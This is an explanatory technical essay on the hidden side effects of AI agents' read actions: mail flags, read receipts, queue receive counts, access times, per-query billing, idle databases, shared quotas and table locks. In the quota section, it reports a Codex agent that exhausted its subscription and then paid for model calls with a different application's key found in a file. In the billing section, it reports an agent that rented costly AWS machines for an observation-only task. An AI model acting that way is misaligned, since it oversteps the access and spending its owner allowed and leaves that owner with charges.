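# Hidden side effects of reading and querying by software agents

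## What an observation action is and where its side effects arise

Software agents are programs that carry out a task for a person by choosing their own steps. Much of their work is reading, such as opening messages, listing files, querying databases and fetching web pages before they change anything. These reads can have side effects, though the effects are often negligible and people usually ignore them. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise the forty unread messages in her inbox. The agent opens each message and writes a decent summary. Although it sent and deleted nothing, all forty messages are now marked as read, and the user has lost the bold type she relied on to find what still needed an answer.

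Opening a message is an observation action, an action an agent takes to learn something. The agent wanted the text of the message. The changed flag is a side effect, which is any change or use of resources that an action causes besides the result the agent wanted. An action is read-only if it leaves the state of its environment unchanged, so opening a message in this mail system is not read-only. The side effect is also hidden if the description available to the agent does not mention it, for instance if the full description is "returns the body of a message".

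### A model of one step

A language model on its own only produces text. To act, it needs tools: functions that it can call, each known to it by a name, a description and a list of inputs. Wölflein, Ferber and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Agents Making Agent Tools*, built an agent that turns published research code into new tools, and their paper writes the working loop down compactly. The state of the work is a pair (h, e), where h is the conversation so far and e is the environment. At each step the model receives h and outputs either a final answer or a tool call. If it outputs a tool call, the surrounding program runs it:

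e → (e′, o)

Here e′ is the environment after the action, and o is the observation, the text or data that comes back. The program adds the call and the observation to h, and the loop starts again. For a read-only action e′ = e, whereas a write action may change e. Even a read-only action changes h, since its purpose is to add an observation.

Whether an action satisfies e′ = e depends on what e includes. In the system that Wölflein and colleagues built, e is a Docker container, an isolated software environment that they can save and restore. They record every write action and combine the commands into a script that rebuilds the container from scratch. The script omits reads, which works only if reads leave the container unchanged. If a supposed read had created a file that a later step needed, the rebuilt container would lack it. An action that fetched a page from a remote server could satisfy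 e′ = e for the container while still adding a line to the server's log, which is outside e.

An agent with access to someone's mail, calendar and company databases is not confined to a container. For such an agent, e must include everything anyone cares about, such as other people's inboxes, a monthly bill and a security team's records, and very few reads are read-only when e is that broad.

The agent also never sees e. It sees only o, a condition that planning theory calls partial observability. *Before Agents Decide* (Liu, Padmanabhan and Viswanathan, 2026) illustrates this with a Rubik's cube behind an interface that shows one face at a time. Even correct reasoning about the visible face cannot reveal the stickers on the others, so the agent has to act to see them. Partial observability is why agents need observation actions, and also why they miss the side effects of those actions. The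 agent that opened forty messages received forty texts, none of which showed that a flag had changed. To find out, it would have had to compare e′ with e, which requires further observations that may have side effects of their own.

### Acting to learn and acting to advance the task

Cognitive scientists call actions of this sort epistemic actions. Kirsh and Maglio (1994), in *On Distinguishing Epistemic from Pragmatic Action*, studied people playing Tetris, a video game about fitting falling shapes into rows. An epistemic action improves the player's own thinking, by uncovering information or by making a mental computation shorter, lighter on memory or less prone to error, whereas a pragmatic action brings the player physically closer to a goal. For example, a player may slide a piece to the left and back, which leaves the board as it was but may teach the player something worth more than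 the time it took.

Kirsh and Maglio drew a consequence for planning theory, which had until then dealt almost entirely with pragmatic actions. If a planner describes situations by their physical state alone, sliding a piece out and back is a pointless loop. The planner has to track what the player knows as well. The pair (h, e) does this for a language-model agent. (Their work also became the source of a claim that players use more such actions as they gain expertise, which Destefano, Lindstedt and Gray (2011), in *Use of Complementary Actions Decreases with Expertise*, dispute. The distinction survives either way.)

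Epistemic actions are a wider class than observation actions. They also include tying a string around a finger as a reminder and sorting nuts and bolts before assembling something. The closest match to observation actions in the 1994 paper is information gathering, such as scouting unfamiliar terrain before choosing a campsite.

An action can be epistemic without being read-only, because "epistemic" describes its purpose and "read-only" describes its effects. Scouting, for example, is epistemic, but it uses up daylight and leaves tracks. Liu and colleagues point out that an action's purpose is not visible in its surface form. An agent might open a message to learn what is in it or to clear the unread counter, and the tool call and the effect on the mailbox would be the same in both cases.

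Some observations cannot be read-only, because the evidence does not exist until the agent disturbs something. Liu and colleagues call these probing actions. In one of their examples, an agent in a simulated science laboratory builds a circuit with an unknown material to test whether the material conducts electricity. They add that studying another agent or a group may change the behaviour the inquiry was meant to reveal.

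### Command-query separation

Programmers met the same problem in their own code. *Command Query Separation* (Fowler, 2005) traces the standard remedy to Bertrand Meyer's *Object-Oriented Software Construction*. The remedy divides a program's operations into queries, which return information, and commands, which change things, and it forbids queries to change anything. Meyer summarizes the rule as "asking a question should not change the answer," and his chapter *Principles of class design* compares a software object to a machine with two kinds of button. Pressing a command button starts the machine, which runs until it stops in a new state. Pressing a query button lights up a display, and pressing it ten times in a row gives the same display each time.

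The chapter's example of a violation is a common function, getint, which reads the next number from an input and returns it. Two calls can return different numbers, so getint() + getint() is not the same as 2 × getint(), and ordinary arithmetic no longer predicts what the program will do. Meyer splits the function into a command that advances to the next number and a query that returns the last number read, however many times it is called. Many agent tools combine the two steps as getint does. For example, if a tool returns the next job from a queue and also removes it, an agent that calls it "just to see what is waiting" takes the job away from whoever was meant to do it.

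The rule permits some changes, since its precise wording prohibits only what Meyer calls abstract side effects. *CA004*, an automatic check for Meyer's programming language Eiffel, explains that in rare but useful designs a query changes something internal without changing any value that outsiders can ask for. Fowler likewise writes of the "observable state" of a system. This exception is sensible inside a single program, because a change that no caller can detect cannot harm any caller.

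The allowance is harder to justify on a shared service, because different people can observe different things. An agent that queries a personnel database cannot see the audit log, which records who accessed what and when, but the auditor can. Where the law requires such a log, a query with no observable side effect would be illegal. *Applications and their side effects* (ploeh blog, 2015) describes auditing as perhaps the most common case in which programmers see no way to follow the rule.

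Meyer's *If I'm not pure, at least my functions are* treats purity, the absence of any change, as a special case of specifying what a routine does not change. This approach suits agents better than a yes-or-no label. A tool's description could say, for example, "leaves the message text and its folder unchanged; sets the read flag", and an agent could plan around that. If the description says only "read-only", the agent has to guess which changes the tool's author meant to rule out.

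### What "safe" means on the web

HTTP, the protocol that browsers and most agents use to fetch things from the web, makes a similar distinction. Every HTTP request names a method. *RFC 9110*, a 2022 standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), defines a method as safe if the client "does not request, and does not expect, any state change" on the server. Reasonable use of a safe method is also not expected to cause harm, loss of property or unusual burden. The four safe methods are GET, HEAD, OPTIONS and TRACE, and GET is the one that fetches a page.

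Its next paragraph says that a server may still do harmful things in response to a safe request. For example, most servers add a line to an access log after every response. The log may fill the disk and bring the server down, but the request that wrote the last line was still safe. Clicking on an advertisement also sends a safe request, even though the link is designed to charge the advertiser's account for each click. By the IETF definition, the client cannot be accountable for this extra behaviour because it did not request it.

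So "safe" describes what the client asks for, not what happens. The HTTP/1.0 specification, in a passage that Connected: Internet Encyclopedia's *Safe Methods* reproduces, already stated that nobody can ensure a GET request has no side effects, and that some sites consider them a feature. The same is true of the newest safe method, QUERY, which Reschke, Snell and Bishop (2026) define in *The HTTP QUERY Method* for searches too long to fit in a web address. QUERY is safe because the client neither requests nor expects a change to the resource it is querying, but the server may still create new resources, such as a stored copy of the results with its own address.

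In everyday use, people tend to drop the definition's careful wording. *HTTP Safety Doesn't Happen by Accident* (Brocklehurst, 2015) quotes the definition in full, including the advertisement example, but then asks readers to remember only that "GET requests don't have side effects." This is good advice for people who build websites. But an agent that fetches pages needs to predict how other people's websites will behave, and the statement is wrong as a prediction.

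The distinction exists mainly to let automated readers, such as search engine crawlers and browsers that load pages in advance, retrieve pages without causing harm. The IETF standard describes how this can fail. Some web-based editing software puts commands into addresses, such as "page?do=delete". The standard requires the site's owner to disable such a command for safe requests. If the owner forgets, a crawler that visits every link will delete pages even though it only makes read requests.

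### One read request, stage by stage

Suppose a manager asks an agent how last month's orders compared with the forecast, and the agent calls a tool that fetches a sales report from the company's document service. The request typically goes through the stages described next, though services differ in order and detail, and many requests skip some stages.

The agent sends its request through a client, the program that handles HTTP for it. If the connection drops, the client may resend the request without telling the agent. HTTP allows this for safe methods because repeating them has the same intended effect. The server may still log each attempt, so a single lookup can leave several log entries. The client also determines whether the query goes in the request's address or its content. Reschke and colleagues note that systems along the way are more likely to log the address than the content,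 so a search with an employee's name and the word "dismissal" in the address may end up in several logs before the server answers.

When an agent logs in, the service checks its credentials. It may update the time of last sign-in, and if the credentials are wrong, it may add one to a count of failed attempts, which locks the account when it gets too high. The service then counts each read against a quota, which limits how much a user or program may request in a period. Each read uses a little of the quota, which other programs in the company often share.

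The server then has to process the request. According to an earlier draft of the QUERY standard (Reschke, Snell and Bishop, 2025), a server handling a safe query can be expected to allocate computing power and memory. Using these resources either costs someone money or slows the responses to everyone else's requests.

In the data store, a read can alter the thing it reads. It may update the report's last-opened date, as it updated the read flags in the inbox, or return an item and remove it, as getint does. The service then writes to its log. In the last stage, notification, the service may tell the report's author that someone has opened it, pass the event to a security monitor, or start another program that was waiting for the event. This can happen seconds or hours after the agent has received its answer and moved on, so this stage is the least likely to show up in any observation.

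### Who bears the effect, and who can undo it

Who bears these effects, whether anyone can reverse them, and whether the agent could have known about them beforehand matter more than the stage at which they arise. The table sorts the effects by these three criteria.

| Stage | Possible effect | Who bears it | Can anyone undo it? | Could the agent have known? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Client | Repeated requests | The service, and whoever pays for requests | No | Only if the client reports its retries |
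| Login | New sign-in time, or a locked account | The account holder | A lock, yes; the sign-in time, rarely | Partly, from the service's rules |
| Quota counter | Smaller remaining allowance | Everyone who shares the allowance | No, but it usually refills | Yes, where the service reports what is left |
| Computing | A charge, or slower service | The payer and other users | No | Sometimes, if the service gives an estimate |
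| Data store | Changed flag or date, or a removed item | The item's owner and other readers | Often, if someone kept the old value | Only if the tool's description mentions it |
| Log | A lasting record | The user in whose name the agent acts, and the auditor | No, by design | Usually, since most servers keep logs |
| Notification | A message to a person or a program | The recipient | No, once someone has acted on it | Rarely |

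These side effects hardly affect the agent. A test that scores the agent on the quality of its summary will not detect them, and neither will the agent unless one causes an error message or exhausts its quota.

Even side effects that the table lists as reversible can be hard to undo. Resetting a read flag takes one call, but if the agent has opened forty messages in a mailbox that already held two hundred read ones, nothing in the mailbox shows which forty to reset. The agent needs to have recorded which messages were unread before it started. Resetting a flag also requires write access, so an agent given read-only access as a precaution may be unable to undo the changes its reading caused.

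Side effects fall into three groups according to whether the agent could have known about them. Some are mentioned in the tool's description, but the agent disregards them. Others are missing from the description but could be predicted from general knowledge, since nearly every server keeps a log and opening an email usually marks it as read. The rest could not be predicted from either source, as when a company has set up its payroll system to start whenever someone opens a particular file. The last two groups are both hidden side effects, but they need different fixes. A more careful agent could have foreseen the log entry, but the payroll problem requires someone to change the tool's description or the payroll setup.

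## Reads that change the item or reveal that it was read

The forty messages in the previous section lost their bold type because the agent's tool sent a command that marked them as read. Mail servers usually offer another command that returns the same text and leaves the message unread, so the effect depends largely on the tool's design.

### The read flag in IMAP

Many mail programs reach a mailbox through IMAP, a protocol for working with messages that stay on the server. The RFC Editor published the current version, IMAP4rev2, in August 2021. In this version, each message carries flags, and mail programs use the Seen flag to show whether a message is read. If a program retrieves a message with the FETCH command and asks for BODY[], the server sends the full message and sets the Seen flag, but if it asks for BODY.PEEK[], the server sends the same text without setting the flag.

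A program can fetch part of a message by naming a section between the brackets, but this still sets the flag, even for BODY[HEADER], which returns only header lines such as the sender and the date. RFC Editor's *RFC Errata* (2012) includes a sample session in which a program downloads the first 20,000 bytes of one part of a message, and the server replies that the message is now seen. An agent that checks only who wrote each message can therefore mark a whole inbox as read. A request for the ENVELOPE, which returns the sender, subject and date as separate fields, does not set the flag.

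When a fetch changes a message's flags, the server should include the new flags in its response to the program that sent the command. But if that program is a tool that passes only the message text to a language model, the tool's author has hidden the change from the agent, probably unintentionally.

Closing a mailbox can do more harm than reading it, because IMAP's CLOSE command permanently removes every message flagged as deleted. Mail programs often flag messages first and remove them later, so an agent that opens a mailbox, reads one message and sends CLOSE may destroy mail that the owner could still have recovered. The UNSELECT command closes the mailbox without removing anything. CLOSE also removes nothing if the agent opened the mailbox with EXAMINE, which gives read-only access.

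Programmers often set the Seen flag by accident because their software chooses the command for them. Di Rocco (2019), in *Fetching emails via imap without setting the "\Seen" flag (BODY.PEEK)*, reported that curl, a widely used data-transfer program, always sent the BODY form instead of BODY.PEEK. Thomas, in *Does ImapClient.GetMessage change the seen attribute?*, found that loading messages through a mail library marked them as read in his Gmail inbox. The library's vendor responded by adding a separate PeekMessage function. Microsoft documents that Outlook does not send the flag-setting form, so downloading a message in Outlook does not by itself mark it as read.

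### Gmail and Outlook through their own interfaces

Agents can also read mail through providers' own programming interfaces, which behave differently from IMAP. According to Google's *Gmail API release notes*, a Model Context Protocol (MCP) server for Gmail has been in developer preview since April 2026. MCP is an open standard that servers use to offer tools to language-model agents.

Gmail marks unread messages with the label UNREAD. The MCP tool for reading one message is get_message, which Google's *MCP Tools Reference* annotates as read-only. An agent can call it with the permission gmail.readonly. Marking a message as read means removing the UNREAD label. This takes a separate request and the stronger permission gmail.modify, according to OpenWork Labs' *Archive, unarchive, mark read or unread, star or change Gmail message labels*.

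Microsoft Graph, the interface to Outlook mail, works the same way. Microsoft's reference page for getting a message lists only read permission as required and describes no change to the message. The response includes a field, isRead, that shows whether the message is marked as read. To change that field, a program has to send a different request, which requires write permission.

Neither company's reference pages explicitly state that reading a message leaves it unread. That conclusion rests on Google's annotation and on the permissions, since an application with no right to change a mailbox should not be able to change it by reading. A forum thread about the mail library Rebex, *api graph search message mark as seen*, also supports it. A developer there wants messages marked as read on opening and cannot find a way to do it through Graph. The vendor then added an option that marks messages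 as read when they are downloaded. An agent built on that library would mark messages as read if the option were on, even though Graph itself does not.

Permissions do not fully control whether a message is marked as read, because the server can change the isRead field itself. Castro (2026), in *Microsoft Graph (Outlook mail)*, describes a reproducible sequence. When an application adds a category to an unread message and then creates a draft reply, the server marks the original message as read, although neither request includes isRead. Castro saw this only if an application had modified the message within roughly the previous ten minutes, or an inbox rule had done so within about two to three and a half minutes. A forum moderator found no documentation of the behaviour and no way to switch it off, and guessed that the service treats a recent change followed by a reply as a sign that the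 user is handling the message. Although creating a draft is a write action, an agent that sorts mail into categories and prepares replies would run this same sequence. Castro's workaround is to set isRead back to false after every draft.

Whether fetching an email marks it as read can therefore depend on the tool. Thomas's Gmail messages were marked as read when his library fetched them over IMAP, but fetching them with Google's own tool should leave them unread.

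### Reads that other people can see

Unlike the read flag, which stays inside the mailbox, a read receipt goes to the sender. The sender requests one with a line in the message's header, and the recipient's mail program may send it. The internet standard for receipts, *Message Disposition Notification* (Hansen and Melnikov, 2017), allows the program to silently ignore the request and recommends not sending receipts by default. It also strongly recommends obtaining the user's consent, and it requires confirmation in some cases, such as when the receipt would go to an address other than the message's return address. If the program cannot ask in those cases, because the user is offline or the software is not interactive, it must not send a receipt. An agent working overnight would often be unable to ask.

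Deleting a message without displaying it can also trigger a receipt that reports the deletion. Microsoft has a trial version of a request that marks every message in a folder as read or unread. One of its settings suppresses read receipts, which suggests that marking messages as read can otherwise send them. An agent that marks everything in an inbox as read may therefore notify senders whose messages it never opened. The agent can first check a field in Microsoft Graph that shows whether the sender asked for a receipt.

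Some senders detect when an email is opened without needing the recipient's consent. They include an image, often a single transparent pixel, that the mail program has to fetch from the sender's server. Each recipient's copy uses a different web address for the image, so a request for it shows the sender who opened the email, when, and from what network address. An agent that fetches the email with get_message does not trigger this request, because it receives the image's address as text and does not load the image. An agent that opens the message in a browser will load the image unless the mail service blocks it.

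A loaded tracking image is weak evidence that a person read the email. Apple's Mail program can load images whether or not anyone opens the message. In *Gmails being marked as read*, a developer of bulk-mail software says there is no way to tell whether a bot or a person opened an email. A sender who trusts tracking images may still act on them, for example by phoning a customer who appears to have just opened an offer.

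Chat services often show participants how far the others have read, and opening a conversation in the app usually moves this marker. For agents, Google Chat separates reading a conversation from marking it as read. Google's *MCP Tools Reference* for Google Chat lists a mark_as_read tool, annotated as destructive and not read-only, that moves the user's read position to the latest message in the conversation. If a message arrives after the agent reads the conversation but before it calls this tool, the tool marks that message as read too, although neither the agent nor the user has seen it.

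Websites can also show the owner of a page who has looked at it. LinkedIn shows members who viewed their profile, by name unless the viewer has chosen to browse privately. In organisations that use Google Docs, people who can edit a document can often see which colleagues viewed it and when. If a recruiter asks an agent to compare twelve possible candidates and the agent opens their profiles from the recruiter's account, all twelve may find out that the recruiter is interested before the recruiter has decided to contact any of them.

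### Reads that use up the item

A message queue holds jobs one program creates until another program, called a worker, picks them up. In Amazon SQS, a hosted queue service, receiving a message hides it from all other consumers for a period called the visibility timeout, which is 30 seconds by default and 12 hours at most. The worker deletes the message when it finishes the job. If no worker deletes it before the timeout ends, the message becomes visible again for another attempt.

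Unlike some other queue services, SQS has no command for looking at a message without receiving it. It counts how many times consumers have received each message. An administrator can set a maximum, and when another receive would exceed it, SQS moves the message to a dead-letter queue, where engineers look for jobs that keep failing.

Suppose the maximum is three and the workers are down for maintenance. An agent checks three times which refunds are waiting, and each check adds one to the count for every refund it receives. When the workers return and request the refunds, that would be the fourth receipt, so SQS sets the refunds aside as failures although no worker has tried to pay them. An engineer can move them back but has to notice them first. People can cause the same problem by viewing messages in Amazon's web console, which also counts as receiving them.

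Reading a message can also delay work that the agent never saw. In a queue that preserves order, hiding one message holds back the later messages in its group, so reading a customer's first order may delay the rest of that customer's orders. An agent that only needs to know how many jobs are waiting can request the queue's approximate message count without receiving any messages.

Single-use links work similarly, except that they don't become available again after a timeout. Services use them for password resets, signing in by email and sharing a password that disappears after one viewing. An agent that opens such a link to see what it does uses it up, and the person who clicks it later gets an error. (Some links carry out an action when a program fetches them, but here the harm is that the link no longer works.) The request may still count as safe under the web standard.

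If the tool returns the whole page, the password is in the conversation history. The agent can still pass it on, but anyone with access to that history can read it. If the tool returns only a summary, the password may be lost to everyone.

HashiCorp Vault, a program for storing passwords and keys, can wrap a secret in a token that works only once to help detect theft. If the token no longer works when the intended recipient tries it, someone else may have opened it, and the recipient should treat the secret as stolen. An agent that unwraps the token just to inspect it creates false evidence of a theft. It could instead look up the token's creation and expiry times without using it up.

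### Reads that change "last accessed" data

Most file systems can record when a program last read each file. Recording every read would require a disk write each time, so Linux by default updates the access time only if it is no later than the file's last change or is more than a day old. If a program reads a file ten times in an hour after a week of no activity, only the first read updates the access time. Listing a folder doesn't change the access times of the files in it, but searching their contents can.

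These dates matter when a rule depends on them. On many Linux systems, a clean-up program deletes temporary files that nothing has read or changed for a set period, commonly ten days. An agent that searches inside these files once a week keeps restarting that period, so the program never deletes them and the disk slowly fills.

Similar rules determine where cloud storage keeps data. Amazon's S3 Intelligent-Tiering moves an object to a cheaper tier after 30 days without access and to a still cheaper one after 90, then returns it to the most expensive tier when someone reads it. Listing objects or checking their size does not count as access. If an agent reads ten thousand old contracts to find one clause, all of them return to the most expensive tier and need another 90 days without access to reach the 90-day tier again.

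When an agent's read changes a file's access time, the change can be only partly undone. A program that saved the old time can restore it, but on Linux this updates another timestamp, the time of last status change, which ordinary programs cannot set. If nobody saved the old time, an investigator can no longer learn from the file system when someone last opened the file before the agent did.

### Forty unread messages

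People already give agents enough access to their inboxes that these problems could occur. In *Agentic Email*, Fowler (2026) reports hearing of agents that read all of a user's mail, decide what to ignore, draft some replies and send others without approval. He is concerned about security and does not discuss read status. Complaints about lost unread marks come from users of ordinary mail connectors. In *How to disable auto-mark SEEN or READ in Gmail*, for instance, a user asks how to stop SuiteCRM, a customer relationship management program, from marking messages as read when it imports them. The developer in *Gmails being marked as read* was replying to a similar complaint about ERPNext, a business management program, although another reply denied that ERPNext was responsible. The following example with an agent is constructed.

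A mailbox holds 240 messages, 40 of them unread, and its owner uses the unread ones as her to-do list. At nine on Tuesday, an agent starts to triage them. Its tool uses a mail program that fetches messages with BODY[], loads images and has the owner's standing permission to send read receipts. Four of the 40 unread messages request a read receipt, and seven contain tracking images. One contains a single-use link to a password, and the agent opens the link to see where it leads. At ten, the owner notices that her list is gone and asks the agent to mark everything as unread again.

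If the agent saved a list of the unread messages before it started, it can easily mark them unread again. Over IMAP, it removes the Seen flag from those forty messages. In Gmail, it would add the UNREAD label, and Google's *Gmail API . users . messages* allows up to 1,000 messages per request. An IMAP list has to use the messages' unique identifiers, not their positions, because positions shift whenever someone removes a message. In one example in the IMAP standard, the server removes messages 3, 4, 7 and 11 and reports the removals as 3, 3, 5 and 8. If the owner removes message 50 during the hour, every saved position above 50 refers to the wrong message.

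Some of what happened between nine and ten is harder to undo. At half past nine the owner looked at her phone, saw no unread mail and agreed to an extra meeting because she seemed to have time. She also remembered two of the messages and opened them, then answered one by email and settled the other by phone. IMAP has a separate Answered flag, so the agent can recognise the first and leave it marked as read. It can't tell that she opened the second, because it had already set that message's Seen flag and her reading changed no flags. When the agent restores the list, it marks the second message as unread even though she has dealt with it.

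Marking the messages as unread does not retract the four receipts already sent. It also does not allow a more accurate receipt later, because Hansen and Melnikov limit a mail program to one receipt per recipient. If the owner first reads a message on Thursday, the program sends nothing. The sender has a receipt from Tuesday and may mistake two days of silence for neglect. Receipts have fields that could correct this impression by recording whether the recipient's action was manual or automatic, and whether the receipt was sent manually or automatically (Ouazana, 2021, *JMAP MDN handling*). But this helps only if the mail program fills in the fields correctly and the sender looks at them.

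The seven image requests also remain in the senders' logs. The password link no longer works, so the owner has to ask for a new link unless the agent kept the password.

The agent may also get a wrong answer when it checks its repair. The developer of a Gmail tool listed on Glama reports that Gmail's search for unread conversations can rely on outdated information. In one mailbox, 86% of the conversations it returned contained no unread message, while a second mailbox had no such errors. The developer measured only these two mailboxes, so the true frequency is unknown. The agent can avoid the problem by requesting each message's labels directly, which Gmail can return without the message text.

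If the tool had used BODY.PEEK[], all forty messages would have stayed unread and the owner would have kept her list. An agent can choose such a tool only if the tool's description mentions the flag. PolicyLayer's *read_email* quotes one such description, of a tool that fetches a message "without marking it as read". The images and the password link would have needed separate precautions, because loading them is unrelated to the flag.

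## Reads that cost money, quota and shared capacity

Even a read that changes no flags or dates and notifies nobody needs a machine to find the data and send it back, and someone pays for that machine. Some services bill the reader. With others, the read can use up quota that other programs on the same account need, slow down other people's requests, or add to the website operator's costs.

### Paying by the amount of data read

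BigQuery is Google's database for analysing very large tables. By default, Google charges for each query by the amount of data it processes, at a list price of $6.25 per tebibyte (about 1.1 trillion bytes). According to Google Cloud's *BigQuery pricing*, the charge covers all the data in every column the query selects, even if the query uses LIMIT to cap the number of rows returned.

Suppose a BigQuery table of orders holds 1 TiB of data in 50 columns of equal size. To see what the table looks like, an agent asks for ten rows with all the columns. It gets back less than a page of text, and its owner pays $6.25, the same as for the whole table. Every row of a single column would have cost about 13 cents. Asking for fewer rows keeps a read small almost anywhere else, but it saves nothing here. A filter can lower the cost if the table's owner has arranged the table for it, for example by storing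 each day's orders separately so that BigQuery can skip the other days.

Cancelling a running query can cost as much as letting it finish, so an agent that notices its mistake after a second may save nothing by stopping. BigQuery doesn't charge for queries that fail or that it answers from a saved result. It bills the person who runs the query, not the owner of the data.

In *Warning*, a post on the HTTP Archive's discussion forum, a user named Tim reported a Google bill of $14,000 for two hours of queries. The HTTP Archive tests millions of websites every month and publishes the results on BigQuery. A maintainer of the archive replied that the charge corresponded to about 2.5 petabytes of data. That matches Google's ordinary price of $6.25 per TiB, at which $14,000 covers 2,240 TiB, or 2.46 petabytes. The maintainer said one month of the archive's most detailed data was 204 terabytes, which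 would cost about $1,160 to read in full, and the archive goes back more than 13 years.

Tim caused this charge with a Python script, not an agent. BigQuery's web page shows how much data a query will process before the user runs it, but Tim saw no estimate because he used Google's Python library, which provides one only if the programmer requests a dry run. An agent would have worked under the same conditions, since agents also reach BigQuery through libraries and tools. A tool that can only run such queries could truthfully be labeled "read-only", but an agent could not learn about the $14,000 charge from that label.

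### Data charges and model charges

An agent that queries a paid database runs up at least two bills. The data service charges for the queries, and the model's provider charges for the text the model reads and writes. Stories about runaway agents often concern only the model provider's bill. *One Unattended Claude Loop Cost a Developer $6,000 Overnight* describes an agent that checked a developer's open pull requests, which are proposed code changes, every 30 minutes. The loop reportedly ran 46 times, and a second session left open in the background added to the cost. The $6,000 paid for model calls, and GitHub, which hosts the pull requests, does not charge for viewing them.

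In *Argo-Bench*, Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues (2026) measured the cost of reading data separately from the cost of model calls. They work at TextQL, which makes data agents. They tested 14 models on 210 tasks, such as finding fraudulent accounts and forecasting costs, for a simulated food delivery company. The agents used BigQuery to query the company's records, which fill 235 tables and 7.5 billion rows. Over 9,869 runs, they scanned 986 TiB. At list price that comes to $6,160, compared with $14,502 for the model calls, so reading data made up about 30% of the total.

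The share varied enormously between models, as these five show.

| Model | Data reads per task | Model calls per task | Reads as share of cost | Data reads per solved task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $0.82 | $4.71 | 15% | $2.37 |
| GPT-6 Astra | $0.61 | $2.71 | 18% | $2.20 |
| Muse Spark 1.3 | $1.63 | $4.89 | 25% | $11.77 |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | $1.31 | $0.42 | 76% | $7.42 |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.65 | $0.06 | 92% | $8.47 |

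Opus costs nearly 80 times as much per task as Luna in model charges alone, but only about eight times as much when data reads are included. Luna's queries are no cheaper than other models', and it solves few tasks, so most of what its owner spends on data goes to tasks it fails. The benchmark's score doesn't include the data charge.

Tomitsuka and colleagues limited each query to 20 GiB, which costs about 12 cents, but they did not limit the number of queries. One Muse Spark run reached $11.36, which takes more than 90 queries even if each one reaches the limit. A spending cap on each query would have stopped Tim's script, but it does little to limit the total spending of an agent that keeps running queries.

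Reading also raises the model bill, because each result is added to the conversation, and the model processes the conversation again at the next step. The owner may therefore pay for a large query result many times, even if the data was free. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) follows one long session of a coding agent in commercial use. At step 261, the last, the model processed 166,721 tokens (fragments of words) and wrote 151. About 84% of that input was history, mostly tool calls and their results. Providers charge less for text they have processed recently, but the discount lapses if the agent pauses for long enough.

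An agent can also spend money on the equipment it uses to look. InfoQ's *AI Agents with Cloud Credentials Are Outrunning Billing Guardrails* describes an operator who gave an agent full access to an Amazon Web Services (AWS) account and told it to scan DN42, a network run by hobbyists. The agent rented five large machines and other equipment, then repeated the set-up several times. The operator found out about the spending from a card payment. The bill was $6,531.30, which AWS later reduced to $1,894. People in the DN42 community estimated that a $5-a-month server would have been enough. The agent's task was only to observe, and the money went on rented machines rather than data or model calls. AWS's billing figures can lag by a day, so an agent that checked its spending after each step might have found nothing wrong.

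### Services that wake up for a query

Some databases pause when nobody is using them, and the owner then pays only for storage. A query resumes the database, which keeps running for a set idle period in case more queries follow. The owner pays for the whole time it runs, even if the query needed only a small part of it.

Snowflake, a widely used data warehouse, bills for computing by the second, with a one-minute minimum each time it starts. By default, it keeps running for ten minutes after the last query. Microsoft's serverless version of Azure SQL Database also bills by the second while the database is awake, and by default the database pauses after an hour of inactivity. The first attempt to connect to a paused Azure database fails while the database wakes, so an agent may conclude that the database is broken when the attempt has actually restarted billing. Like Snowflake, Google's BigQuery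 has a one-minute minimum for customers who pay for computing time instead of data processed.

Here is how this affects an agent that checks for news. Suppose a shop asks an agent to watch for orders of a recalled product. The agent runs a two-second query every 15 minutes, which is 96 queries a day and a little over three minutes of work. The database pauses after five idle minutes, so each check keeps it awake for about five minutes:

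96 × 5 minutes = 480 minutes = 8 hours

The shop pays for roughly 150 times as much computing as the checks used. If a query takes q minutes, the database pauses after d idle minutes and the agent checks every T minutes, the database is awake for a fraction (q + d)/T of the day, or all day if that exceeds 1. The checks would keep the database awake for 16 hours a day with Snowflake's ten-minute idle period, and all day with Azure's one-hour period.

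This assumes that nobody else is using the database. During office hours, analysts already keep it running, so the agent's checks add almost nothing to the cost, and nearly all of the extra cost arises at night. If three teams each run such an agent and the checks are staggered five minutes apart, the database runs around the clock, but if all three agents check at the same time, it runs for only 8 hours a day.

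Snowflake can return a saved result without waking if the data has not changed and the new query has the same text as the old one. An agent can easily miss this saving by asking for "orders since 14:15" and later for "orders since 14:30", because the texts differ and the database wakes. If the agent instead repeated a fixed query for all orders of the recalled product, Snowflake could return the saved result until an order came in or something else in the table changed.

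### Quotas shared by everything on one credential

Services with quotas usually count requests per credential (the password, key or token a program presents) or per account. An agent that uses its owner's credential therefore shares a quota with the owner's other software.

GitHub normally allows a signed-in user 5,000 requests an hour, counted across all the programs that act for that user. Suppose a developer asks an agent which pull requests have gone stale across her company's 60 code repositories. The agent lists the pull requests in each repository, then fetches the description, comments and test results of 30 pull requests in each. That comes to 60 + 60 × 30 × 3 = 5,460 requests. GitHub refuses the last 460, as well as the two requests that the developer's release script sends a few minutes later. The script fails, though no one mentioned a release in the agent's conversation. The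 quota refills within the hour, but that may be too late for the release.

Quotas on data work the same way. Google Cloud's *Estimate and control costs* recommends a daily limit on the data a project or user can process, after which they can run no more queries. A limit for the whole project protects the company from a bill like Tim's. But if an agent uses up the limit by three in the afternoon, the queries for that evening's invoices fail too. A limit for each user avoids this only if the agent has its own account.

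An agent that reaches a limit may also look for another way to pay. In *My codex session hit its subscription limit*, a post on OpenAI's forum, a user of the coding agent Codex reports that the agent used up its subscription allowance and then wrote a program that bought model calls with a pay-as-you-go key. The key belonged to the application the user was developing and was in the folder where the user had run the agent. One day of this cost $453. These were again charges for model calls, not data reads, and the story rests on one user's account. Still, a quota on one credential gives little protection if the agent can read another credential from a file.

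### Locks and crowding

Reads can also delay other people's work. In the PostgreSQL database, an ordinary read takes a lock on the table, which makes conflicting operations wait. This is the weakest kind of lock, so it delays changes to the table's structure, such as adding a column, but not other reads or ordinary changes to the data.

Suppose an agent starts a 20-minute read of the customers table at 14:00. At 14:01 a developer's program tries to add a column to the table and has to wait for the agent's read to finish. At 14:02 the company's website tries to look up a customer. This lookup doesn't conflict with the agent's read, but it does conflict with adding the column, so PostgreSQL queues it behind that change. The website can't look up any customers until 14:20, while the agent sees only a slow query that eventually succeeds.

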